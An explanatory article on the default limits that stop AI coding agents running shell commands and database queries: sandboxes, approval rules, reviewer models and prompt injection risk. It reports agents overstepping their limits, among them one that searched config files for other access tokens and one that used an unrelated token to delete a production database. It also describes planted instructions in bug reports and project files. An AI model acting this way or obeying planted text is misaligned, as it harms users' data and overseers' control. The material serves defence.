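# Why some AI assistants refuse to run shell commands or database queries, and how that default affects prompt injection risk

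## What happens when an assistant says it cannot run a command?

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can edit files, start programs and query databases for a user. Many assistants take some of these actions only after a person approves them or changes a setting. A user who requests an action may therefore get a correct command that the assistant has not run. A default refusal is any case in which an assistant with unchanged settings does not carry out a requested action, whichever part of the system stops it.

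Much of the argument about default refusals concerns prompt injection, an attack in which text placed in a model's input makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the assistant reads while working, such as a web page, a file or a database row.

### From a sentence to an action

Suppose a user types "log in to my server over SSH and restart the web service". SSH is a protocol for opening a shell on another computer over a network, and a shell is a program that runs text commands with the rights of the logged-in user. Another user types "delete the duplicate rows in the customer table". This usually takes a raw query, which is free-form text in the database language SQL, rather than a fixed operation with a few parameters, such as "look up customer 4127".

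A language model cannot run a shell command or database query by itself, because it only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out, blocks or holds back the actions the model proposes. An agent is a language model with tools that works in a loop. It reads, chooses an action, sees the result and continues. Each action is a tool call, a structured request from the model to the harness. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call has an identifier, a tool name and an input.

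For the SSH request, the model calls a shell tool with one line of text that starts the SSH program, names the server and gives the restart command. The harness passes that line to the shell on the user's machine. The SSH program connects to the server using the user's key, and the server restarts the web service if the user's account there has permission. The harness returns the command's output to the model as a tool result, matched to the call by its identifier. A careful agent then makes another call to check that the service is running again.

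The database request takes more turns. The model has to find out which columns the table has, settle what counts as a duplicate (such as the same email address, or the same name and postcode), and list the matching rows before sending the query that deletes them. It can reach the database by starting a database client in the shell or by using an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2025) gives querying databases as an example of what such tools do. Either way, the database deletes the rows because the query comes from an account with permission to delete them.

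### Five places where the action can stop

Sometimes the assistant has no suitable tool. In a chat window with no link to the user's computer, it can write the SSH command but can't run it. A tool that runs on the maker's own machines may not help either. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools such as the shell, which run in the user's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. A computer there would not normally hold the key to the user's server. An administrator can also take a tool away. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a rule that denies the shell tool by its bare name removes the tool from the model's context.

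Even when the tool is available, the model may decline to call it because of its training or its instructions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) note in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI trains its model to obey policy even where the local environment enforces no rules. An instruction in a project file, such as "never touch the production database", may also be enough to stop the duplicate-rows job before it starts. But Anthropic states that instructions shape what Claude tries to do and do not change what Claude Code allows, so this kind of stop depends on the model reading the instruction and following it.

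Once a call exists, the harness can check it against fixed rules. Claude Code looks first for a rule that denies the call, then for one that requires approval, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. If the call requires approval, the harness shows a person an approval prompt, which describes one proposed action and asks them to allow or deny it. For the restart, the user would see the full SSH command and choose yes or no. A scripted run may have nobody to answer the prompt. Anthropic notes that when such a run of Claude Code starts in the mode that asks a person, the harness denies calls that need approval unless a rule or another program approves them.

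The delete query is less certain to trigger a prompt. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it lets each application decide how. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool call when the tool's own label marks it as destructive. This protection depends on the label, which a general query tool that handles both reading and deleting may not have.

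A second model, called a reviewer model, can take the person's place and allow or deny the agent's proposed actions. It could treat the two example requests quite differently. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's reviewer treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive unless the user has configured something more exact, and blocks interactive shells into such hosts by default. A user can clear most blocks by describing the exact action, and someone who names the server and asks for the restart has come close to doing that.

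The person who asked for the duplicates to be removed authorised a deletion without saying which rows to delete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. Anthropic wants its reviewer to block the resulting deletion because the job may belong to somebody else. Claude Code's review requests also leave out tool results, so the reviewer would not see the agent's list of duplicates. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex reviewer typically sees relevant tool outputs along with the user's messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

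The last place a command can fail is the sandbox, where the operating system, a container or a virtual machine limits which files and networks the command can reach. The harness has let the command start, but the sandbox blocks any effect outside those limits. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system applies the boundary to the running process, so it holds whatever the model chose to run. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that in Codex the same limits apply to programs the command starts. Codex commands have no network access by default, so an SSH command inside the sandbox cannot reach the server. Codex then has to request permission to go outside the sandbox, so a person or reviewer gets involved only after the command has reached the sandbox boundary.

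A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but the command can still do harm within those limits. A shell command with no network access cannot delete rows from a customer table on another machine, but it can delete them from a database file in the project folder if the agent is allowed to edit that file. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so a query sent through an MCP server is subject to the permission rules but not to the sandbox.

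How often users see any of this depends heavily on the set-up. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and the other 720 went to a reviewer model, which denied 7. After 4 of those denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked. If a person had reviewed those 720 actions instead, each would have been an interruption. The ratios come from one company's staff and would shift with a different sandbox configuration, but they suggest that the same agent can seem obstructive or almost unobtrusive depending on whether a person or a model reviews its requests.

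### The same sentence from five causes

In each of these cases the user may read the same sentence, "I can't run that command," because the model usually writes it. When Claude Code's reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Codex does much the same. The model then paraphrases that result for the user. If the assistant has no tool, the model writes an explanation without a tool result.

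The paraphrase can be wrong. Sandbox failures are the most likely to mislead because the model has only the error text and must infer the cause. The *Sandbox* section of one coding agent's built-in instructions directs the model to explain why it thinks a failure "could be due to sandboxing", and gives "Operation not permitted" as an example. The same error appears on computers with no sandbox when a user tries to change someone else's file. Similarly, a sandbox, a firewall or a switched-off server could prevent an SSH connection from opening.

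Sometimes the harness gives the model misleading information. Claude Code's reviewer can fail to reach a verdict because a separate safety filter, reacting to something earlier in the conversation, refuses the review request. Anthropic reports that before version 2.1.225, the model then received the same rejection message as after a real block. It could therefore tell the user that an action was unsafe when the reviewer had not judged it. In later versions, the message states that the denial is not a judgement about the action. Codex also distinguishes timeouts from denials, and its message to the agent states that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

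The harness's records are better evidence of what happened than the model's account. OpenAI's security staff use such records when odd behaviour by Codex triggers an alert. An analysis agent goes through the logs of the original request, tool activity, approval decisions, results and any network blocks, and people review its findings. An ordinary user can do a simpler check by looking for the tool call in the session transcript.

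| What the transcript and settings contain | Where the action probably stopped |
|---|---|
| No tool call, and no shell or database tool in the session | The assistant has no such tool |
| No tool call, although a suitable tool is available | The model declined |
| A tool call with an approval prompt, or a denied call that matches a rule in the settings | A fixed rule or a person |
| A tool call with a reviewer's denial, such as "Denied by auto mode classifier" in Claude Code or an entry among the Auto-review denials in Codex | The reviewer model |
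| A tool call that started and came back with a file or network error | The sandbox, or an ordinary fault |

Many denials from Claude Code's reviewer include the name of the matching rule, such as "[Production Deploy]". A line that begins "Not run" means the harness blocked the call without a verdict from the reviewer, so the command itself may not need fixing. To tell a sandbox block from an ordinary fault, the user can run a harmless command, such as a read query but not the deletion, against the same server or database in a normal terminal. If that also fails, the sandbox is probably not the cause.

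### Refusing to act and refusing a subject

People also say that an assistant "refused" when it will not discuss something, such as how to make a weapon. That kind of refusal is about content, so it covers written answers as well as actions. A default refusal applies only to execution, so the assistant that will not restart the service will normally still write out the SSH command and explain each part, and the user can paste it into a terminal. Asking for the command as text is therefore a quick way to tell which kind of refusal it is. Claude Code's defaults make the same distinction. Its reviewer lets the agent write security-related code as part of a task but blocks production deployments and database migrations, however ordinary their content.

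A refusal to explain weapons guards against what the user might do, but an agent might take a dangerous action even when the user has no bad intentions. Anthropic lists four reasons this might happen: the agent is overeager and does more than the user would approve, it misjudges how far the effects will spread, a prompt injection has redirected it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations against a production database, which the company attributes to the model taking initiative its user had not intended.

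## What do assistants allow by default, and what reasons do their makers give?

As of the end of 2026, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run many shell commands without asking a person. Codex lets commands act freely inside the project folder without network access, and a person must approve anything beyond that. In most sessions that a user starts by hand, Claude Code sends any command that isn't plainly harmless to a reviewer model. Until August 2026, its stricter default was to send these commands to a person.

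These defaults now apply to more than programmers' tools. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, covers both the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex and recommends the same starting mode for each. The makers leave most such pages undated and revise them often, so the last column below gives a date when the wording was current.

| Product | Commands that run unasked | Files | Network | Who decides the rest | Maker's page |
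|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Routine commands inside the workspace | Edits in the workspace, except a few protected folders | Off for commands | The user | OpenAI, current on 7 June 2026 |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Routine commands inside the workspace | Reads and edits in the workspace | Only after asking | The user | OpenAI, current on 3 September 2026 |
| Codex cloud | Commands inside a container that OpenAI runs | The container, with no access to the user's computer | On during setup, off once the agent starts | The user, who can turn on internet access for the environment | OpenAI, current on 7 June 2026 |
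| Claude Code, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | Read-only commands, and others that the reviewer model allows | Edits in the working directory, with a prompt before the first read outside it | The reviewer model checks commands that use it | The reviewer model, then a person after repeated blocks | Anthropic, current on 24 November 2026 |
| Claude Code, scripted runs | Read-only commands | Reads in the working directory | Only with advance permission | Rules or programs that the user sets up beforehand; the harness denies everything else | Anthropic, current on 24 November 2026 |

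### Codex and the workspace boundary

When Codex runs on a user's own computer, its sandbox mode controls what commands can access, and its approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. By default, commands can write only to the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`).

Codex also checks at launch whether the folder is under version control, meaning that a program such as Git keeps earlier versions of the files. It recommends the default pair if the folder is, and a read-only mode in which edits and commands need approval if not. Without version control, a bad edit may be permanent. These recommendations fit OpenAI's advice to save changes to Git often so that the user can roll them back in small steps.

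The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only even inside the workspace. An agent that could write to `.git` could damage the version history needed to undo its other edits.

Turning on the network setting gives commands unrestricted access to the internet unless the user also turns on a separate filter, which is off by default. Someone who changes only the network setting to get one SSH connection working therefore lets commands reach every other server too. The filter blocks all outside destinations except those the user lists. It also blocks private addresses, such as those on a company's internal network, unless the user adds an exact exception.

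By default, Codex searches the web through an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. OpenAI says this lowers the exposure to prompt injection, but that users should still treat the results as untrusted. A page could already have contained an attacker's hidden instructions when OpenAI indexed it. If the user chooses full access, which removes the sandbox, web search also switches to live results by default.

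Codex cloud works in two phases. During setup, the container can reach the network to install the software the project needs, and it can use secrets the user has configured, such as passwords and access keys. Before the agent starts, Codex removes those secrets and, by default, cuts the network connection. A planted instruction that the agent reads later cannot make it leak the removed secrets, but the project's source code is still in the container.

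With its default settings, Codex cloud probably could not restart the web service in the earlier example. An SSH connection needs a route to the server and usually a key, and by default the agent has no route. If the user turns on internet access, the agent still lacks any key supplied as a secret. The code container inside any chat assistant also needs a route and usually a key, whatever the model is willing to do. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the network setting uses a list of allowed domains. In October 2026, Anthropic changed the error message shown when a web page's host may be outside that list, so that Claude can name the host the user would have to allow.

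When OpenAI first gave its cloud agent internet access, it left the feature off by default. In *Codex agent internet access*, the software developer Simon Willison called this approach sensible. OpenAI offered users who turned the feature on a list of 71 permitted domains that distribute software packages, but Willison noted that any of them might offer a way to send data out. Users could also restrict the agent to the types of web request that normally only fetch data, which Willison thought wise because of this risk.

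The ChatGPT desktop app has two permission modes that are looser than the default, automatic review and full access. OpenAI leaves each out of the permissions menu until the user enables it in the settings. Enabling a mode adds it to the menu but does not select it or change existing chats.

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes further changes that August. OpenAI removed `--full-auto`, a shortcut that let Codex work in the workspace without approval prompts. The help text had never listed it, but many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent without interruption. Scripts can still get similar freedom, but they now have to specify a sandbox mode. Codex's sandbox on Linux and Windows also began to fail closed, blocking a forbidden path where it might previously have let the command through. Vaughan also reports that OpenAI retired `untrusted`,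 an approval policy under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set.

### How Claude Code's default changed during 2026

At the start of 2026, Claude Code's default permissions required a person to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published on 24 March, called these defaults "purposefully conservative". The same announcement introduced auto mode, in which a reviewer model makes the approval decisions. Anthropic presented it as a safer alternative to the setting that skips permission checks.

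Auto mode began as a research preview for the Team plan. Developers had to switch it on with a command-line option, and in the desktop app it was off until someone enabled it in the organisation's settings. It became generally available on 10 July and remained optional.

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), dated 7 August, that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default from 14 August. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, though some would be asked once whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers and those who pay for the programming interface (API) stayed on the old default to give their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to move them within about a month.

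On 25 September, according to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default for interactive sessions that ran through third-party providers, such as Amazon's and Google's cloud services, or had usage reporting turned off. On 28 September, it became the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, so enterprise users who had set nothing got the same default as individual subscribers.

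On 29 September, Anthropic extended the auto default to some scripted runs, mainly those that used third-party providers or had usage reporting turned off. It reversed the change on 16 October, and the changelog gives no reason. Since then, a scripted run with no chosen mode has started in Manual mode, which asks a person, even though nobody may be there to answer. Someone who moves a working task from the terminal into a nightly script may therefore meet refusals for commands that ran the day before.

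In a note added to its August announcement on 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in "most Claude apps" on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before it became the default for their organisations. Auto mode was already the default for Claude Code in the terminal on every plan.

Interactive sessions still start in Manual mode in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, though users can switch. Administrators elsewhere can set a default for everyone or turn auto mode off. Anthropic introduced the new default in version 2.1.228 for Mac and Linux and 2.1.233 for Windows, so two colleagues on the same plan can see different behaviour if one of them has not updated.

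Claude Code ignores any setting in a project's own settings files that would start it in auto mode or skip permission checks. Otherwise, a stranger could publish a project that turned off approval prompts for anyone who downloaded it.

The changelog also includes small changes that make Claude Code more cautious. In October, Anthropic stopped treating one code-checking program as read-only, so Claude Code now asks before running it. Since November, when Anthropic's server cannot check an action in some sessions, Claude Code asks the user or denies the call instead of falling back on its own reviewer. The default is still looser overall, so a user may see fewer prompts, but some of them may be new.

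### What runs unasked in auto mode

Auto mode lets Claude Code edit files in the working directory and take read-only actions without review. Most other actions go to the reviewer model unless a fixed rule allows or blocks them first. While auto mode is on, the harness suspends any permission broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule that approves every Python command, because it would let almost any action bypass the reviewer.

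By default, the reviewer allows the agent to install software the project already lists as required, fetch web pages, and push changes to any ordinary branch of the user's current repository. It also lets the agent read a `.env` file, which often holds passwords and keys, and send a credential to the service it belongs to. Many programs cannot run without these credentials.

Actions blocked by default include running code straight from a download, sending sensitive data externally, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Anthropic's published summary covers database migrations but has no separate entry for ordinary SQL queries. The request to delete duplicate customers would probably fall under a more general rule, which blocks the agent from deleting a stateful resource (one that stores data) if the agent did not create it in the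 session and the user did not name it. If the user names the table, the reviewer has more reason to allow the query, even though the name does not identify the right rows.

The user's messages also affect the default. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block a push it would otherwise allow. This protection can disappear in a long session, because Claude Code shortens old conversation to save space and may drop the message. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

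Users can prohibit an action more easily than they can permit one. For example, "You can force-push" does not lift the block on overwriting a branch's history, because the user has to name the branch. No wording is meant to lift the block on sending code or secrets to an outside party, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### The makers' reasons

OpenAI justifies its defaults by describing the Codex controls as a way to protect "your code and data" and reduce the risk of misuse. On network access, it warns that prompt injection can cause the agent to "fetch and follow untrusted instructions". In a warning about internet access for the cloud agent, which Willison quotes, OpenAI also lists the risks of stolen code or secrets, malware, software vulnerabilities, and content with restrictive licences.

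OpenAI illustrated the danger with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains instructions to run a command and post the output. The command would send the most recent change in the user's code to an outside server. With network access off, the command could run but would send nothing, so OpenAI can let Codex run routine commands without asking the user while blocking their access to the internet.

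Anthropic puts more weight on mistakes by the agent itself. It designed auto mode to stop actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", and the three internal incidents in its August announcement involved no attacker. In one, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked all three. Anthropic selected these cases, so they don't show how often the reviewer misses such an action, but they explain why a default might restrict an agent even when its user and the material it reads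 are trustworthy.

Anthropic argues that it stopped asking people for permission because many were approving prompts out of habit. It reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because it misses the point of the task, which has little to do with spotting danger. The two figures are therefore consistent with inattention but don't establish it. Anthropic also cites tests in which the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

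Users' settings are stronger evidence that the old default was failing in practice. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. A reviewer model would have added a check to those sessions, which had almost none, but it removed one for users who had been reading every prompt carefully. Anthropic said it wanted to find out whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which doesn't establish whether it is as safe as a careful user.

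Anthropic also openly gives a commercial reason. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, which makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks. Anthropic sells these models, so it gains from longer runs. That is a reason to want independent tests of its safety findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

OpenAI described much the same problem in April. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Codex users had been choosing between a default that "requires frequent human approval" and a full-access mode that reduces friction but also oversight. OpenAI also responded with a reviewer model, but made it optional. OpenAI's published settings from its own use of Codex turn the reviewer on and rule out running without a sandbox. Anthropic likewise uses auto mode as its internal default. Both companies therefore trust a reviewer model with their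 own work, but they disagree about whether customers should get one by default.

Neither company presents its default as sufficient. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of human review for sensitive operations. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI provides a setting for network access but labels that access an elevated risk.

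### Published rules on instructions in tool results

Both makers also publish rules for their models' behavior that address planted instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority by default to instructions in tool outputs, quoted text or attached files. The model should treat them as information unless the user or another party with authority has told it to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not simply obey them.

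Under either rule, the agent should treat a customer record that says "also export this table" as data, not as an instruction. Cases are harder when the user wants the agent to follow something it reads, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation. The user has given those steps some authority, and the agent has to judge whether a particular step belongs to the installation or someone has slipped it in.

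Project instruction files make the boundary even less clear. Claude Code reads standing instructions from `CLAUDE.md`, and Anthropic gives its reviewer model the contents of that file along with the user's messages. This is useful when the user wrote the file, but a downloaded project may come with a `CLAUDE.md` that a stranger wrote.

Behaviour rules are instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. Soldani (2026) writes in the handbook *Claude Code Complete* that people most often lose control of an agent because they confuse instructions with enforced limits. Soldani thinks an organisation that wants its standards enforced has to put them in managed settings, which users cannot remove. The handbook is independent, and Soldani checked it against Anthropic's documentation in November.

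To supplement Claude's own judgement, Anthropic uses a separate detector that scans web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to redirect Claude and inserts a warning when it finds one. Claude still reads the suspicious text, so the warning helps only if Claude heeds it. Anthropic also omits tool results from the reviewer's requests so that text in those results cannot manipulate the reviewer directly.

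## Why are a shell and a raw database connection riskier than other tools?

A shell can do far more than a file editor, so Codex and Claude Code run most shell commands in a sandbox or have a reviewer model check them, but let an agent edit project files freely.

Suppose a shop gives its support assistant a tool that looks up an order by number. When a customer asks about order 1042, the model supplies the number and the harness puts it into a query that the shop's programmers wrote beforehand. If the model supplies the wrong number, the customer may see somebody else's order. That is about the worst this tool can do, because the programmers gave it no other query.

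A raw query tool takes the whole query from the model, so the database account's permissions are the main limit on what the query can do. A shell can usually do even more. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) divides the effects of a coding agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing commands. It calls execution the broadest because an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets, rewrite version history or install software, all with the user's privileges.

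### One SQL tool under two accounts

The table below compares the same SQL tool connected through two different accounts. One account belongs to the database administrator. The other can only read, add, change and delete rows in the orders table.

| What the query would do | Administrator account | Account limited to the orders table |
|---|---|---|
| Read order 1042 | Works | Works |
| Read every order the shop has taken | Works | Works |
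| Set every price in the orders table to zero | Works | Works |
| Read the customer table | Works | Fails |
| Remove the orders table itself | Works | Fails |
| Create an account, or give an existing one more rights | Works | Fails |
| Start a program on the database server | Works in some systems, such as PostgreSQL | Fails |

The model can send the same text in both cases. The database accepts or rejects it based on the account's rights, regardless of whether a misunderstanding, a planted instruction or a sensible plan led the model to send it. Where the last row applies, an administrator account also gives the model something close to a shell on the server.

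An assistant using the limited account can still ruin the orders table, because permission to change a table normally covers all its rows. Making the account read-only would prevent that, but the assistant could still disclose every order. To confine the assistant to order 1042, the shop needs the narrow tool or a database rule that restricts the account to particular rows.

### What SSH adds

An agent asked to restart a web service over SSH has one task on one machine, but the key it uses normally opens a full shell on the server. A command run in that shell can use anything the server account can use. That may include the web service's configuration file, which often holds the password to the production database (the live one that customers depend on). It may also include keys to other machines, or a route to internal servers that accept no connections from outside the company.

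NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* identifies the folder where users keep their SSH keys as a major target for theft, because the keys give access to other systems. An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to use every key the developer has collected, including keys for servers the developer has forgotten.

Once the SSH program has connected, remote commands run under the server's rules, outside any sandbox on the laptop. The project's version history won't restore a file that the agent deletes on the server.

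An administrator can restrict an SSH key to one fixed command. A key set up to restart the web service will then do only that, whatever command the agent sends.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Restricting a key in this way follows the principle of least privilege, which gives every program only the rights it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, discussed how to secure Multics, an early operating system that many people shared. He credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

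Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that its main benefit was to limit the damage from "an accident or error". They also expected it to make improper use of a privilege less likely and to leave fewer programs to check when someone suspected misuse.

Least privilege is hard to apply to a coding agent because someone has to know in advance what the job requires. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, but a coding agent may correct a typo in the morning and move a database in the afternoon, and its user may not know which commands either task will take. A shell spares developers from writing hundreds of narrow tools, which is a large part of why agents have one. Some research harnesses, including one by Bouras and colleagues, try to predict the necessary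 rights from the user's request before the agent starts work.

The 1975 paper also sets out fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The paper credits this idea to E. Glaser in 1965. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares it to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

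The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes in the rules less harmful and easier to notice. If someone leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted actions, the system refuses it and the user soon notices. Leaving a harmful action off a list of forbidden actions lets the system carry it out, and nobody may notice during normal use.

A list of forbidden commands is especially unreliable for a shell. A user could forbid the shell's ordinary delete command, but a short script or the project's own cleanup program can delete files too. An agent might use one of these to finish its task without trying to get around the rule. With a list of permitted commands, an omission would instead cause the agent to refuse a harmless program, so some of the refusals that annoy users are an expected result of using this kind of list.

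Approval prompts resemble separation of privilege, another of the eight principles. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that a single accident or deception cannot open it. The agent's proposal acts as one key and the person's approval as the other, but this adds protection only if the person can tell what the action will do.

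### The confused deputy

A program can also cause damage even when every permission check works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output.

The compiler also saved statistics on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in the compiler's folder. The company's billing file was in the same folder. A user learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in that folder and let it overwrite the billing records.

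Hardy explained why the obvious repairs would not work. The compiler could refuse any output file in its own folder, but a user with proper access might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever new ones were added. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of two authorities it was using, then found that some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file had become so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

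Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sets of rights, one from the user who ran it and another from Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart. His solution was capabilities, unforgeable tickets that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. Someone with no ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it, even if they knew its name.

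Bouras and colleagues describe coding agents as confused deputies because the harness has the user's privileges while the model chooses what to use them on. When an agent's command names a file, the operating system checks whether the user may open that file, because the command runs as the user. The check usually passes. It doesn't cover whether the user wanted the file opened or whether the idea came from a bug report the agent had just read. The report's author may have no access to the user's computer, but could plant an instruction that gets the agent to use the user's access.

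Hardy's compiler received a file name as a separate input and used it exactly as given. An agent instead reads a request in ordinary language, along with any files and web pages it has opened, and works out which file, server or key to use. It can therefore misuse its authority even when nobody has given it a harmful name, for instance by finding a key created for one purpose and using it for another.

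### When the text of a command doesn't show its effect

An approval prompt usually shows a person the text of a command, but the command's effect also depends on the account it runs under, the current folder and the files it reads. For example, the query that deletes duplicate customers will also delete their orders if the database has a rule that removes a customer's orders along with the customer, even though the word "orders" appears nowhere in the query.

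Running a project's tests presents a similar problem. Bouras and colleagues point out that pytest, a common testing program, loads the project's own code, so a short, familiar command can run anything in that code. NVIDIA makes the same point about harnesses, which can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor or control what happens inside the programs the command launches.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a production database to a two-word command that didn't specify what it would delete, an incident he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. Against Claude's advice, he put the new site in the same Terraform set-up as an existing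 platform for online courses, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine so Claude could compare the two sets of resources.

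Claude unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the current one. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` as a "cleaner and simpler" way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the command run. It deletes whatever the state file lists, which now included the course platform. It deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers, along with the automatic backups.

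The same command would have had a quite different effect before the state file changed. Grigorev saw Claude's proposal and could have stopped it, but he had not noticed the swap, so reading the command more carefully would probably not have helped. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested.

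Anthropic instructs Claude Code's reviewer model to judge an action by its real effect instead of the text of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should assess the script's contents. This helps when the agent wrote the dangerous part itself. A deletion that depends on a state file from another computer is harder to judge, because the reviewer's input does not include the files the agent reads. The reviewer might still block the deletion because the user never named the affected resources, but it could not confirm what the command would destroy.

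### Actions that nobody can undo

Files deleted through the shell can be hard to recover if they aren't under version control, because the shell's delete command normally bypasses the recycle bin. A database can reverse a change until it is committed (made permanent), but many database programs commit each command as soon as it succeeds. After that, undoing the change usually requires a backup.

An agent that runs 200 commands a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every thousand will make one such mistake every five days on average. That may be tolerable if each mistake takes a few minutes to reverse, but if the agent can delete the production database, a company could lose its customer records through a single mistake. If the harness could reliably identify irreversible actions, asking the user to approve only those would interrupt them far less than asking them to approve all 200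 commands.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on things the agent has no reason to check. Grigorev expected to recover from AWS's nightly backups, but AWS had deleted them along with the database. He paid for a higher level of support, and AWS staff found a copy he could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, tests every day that he can restore one, and runs every destructive command himself.

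Restoring a backup does not undo a disclosure. Once other people can read a password or access token, the owner has to cancel and replace it. If the agent has sent out customer records, the company has no equivalent remedy.

### Damage without an attacker

The examples Anthropic has published from its internal incident log began with routine requests. In one, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

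Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both incidents, along with the attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, to overeagerness. In another logged incident, an agent ran into an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking the user for help.

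An agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, did much the same. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match.

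The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete storage. The agent used it in a single shell command that sent a request to Railway, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. The agent didn't need a database tool or password to do this.

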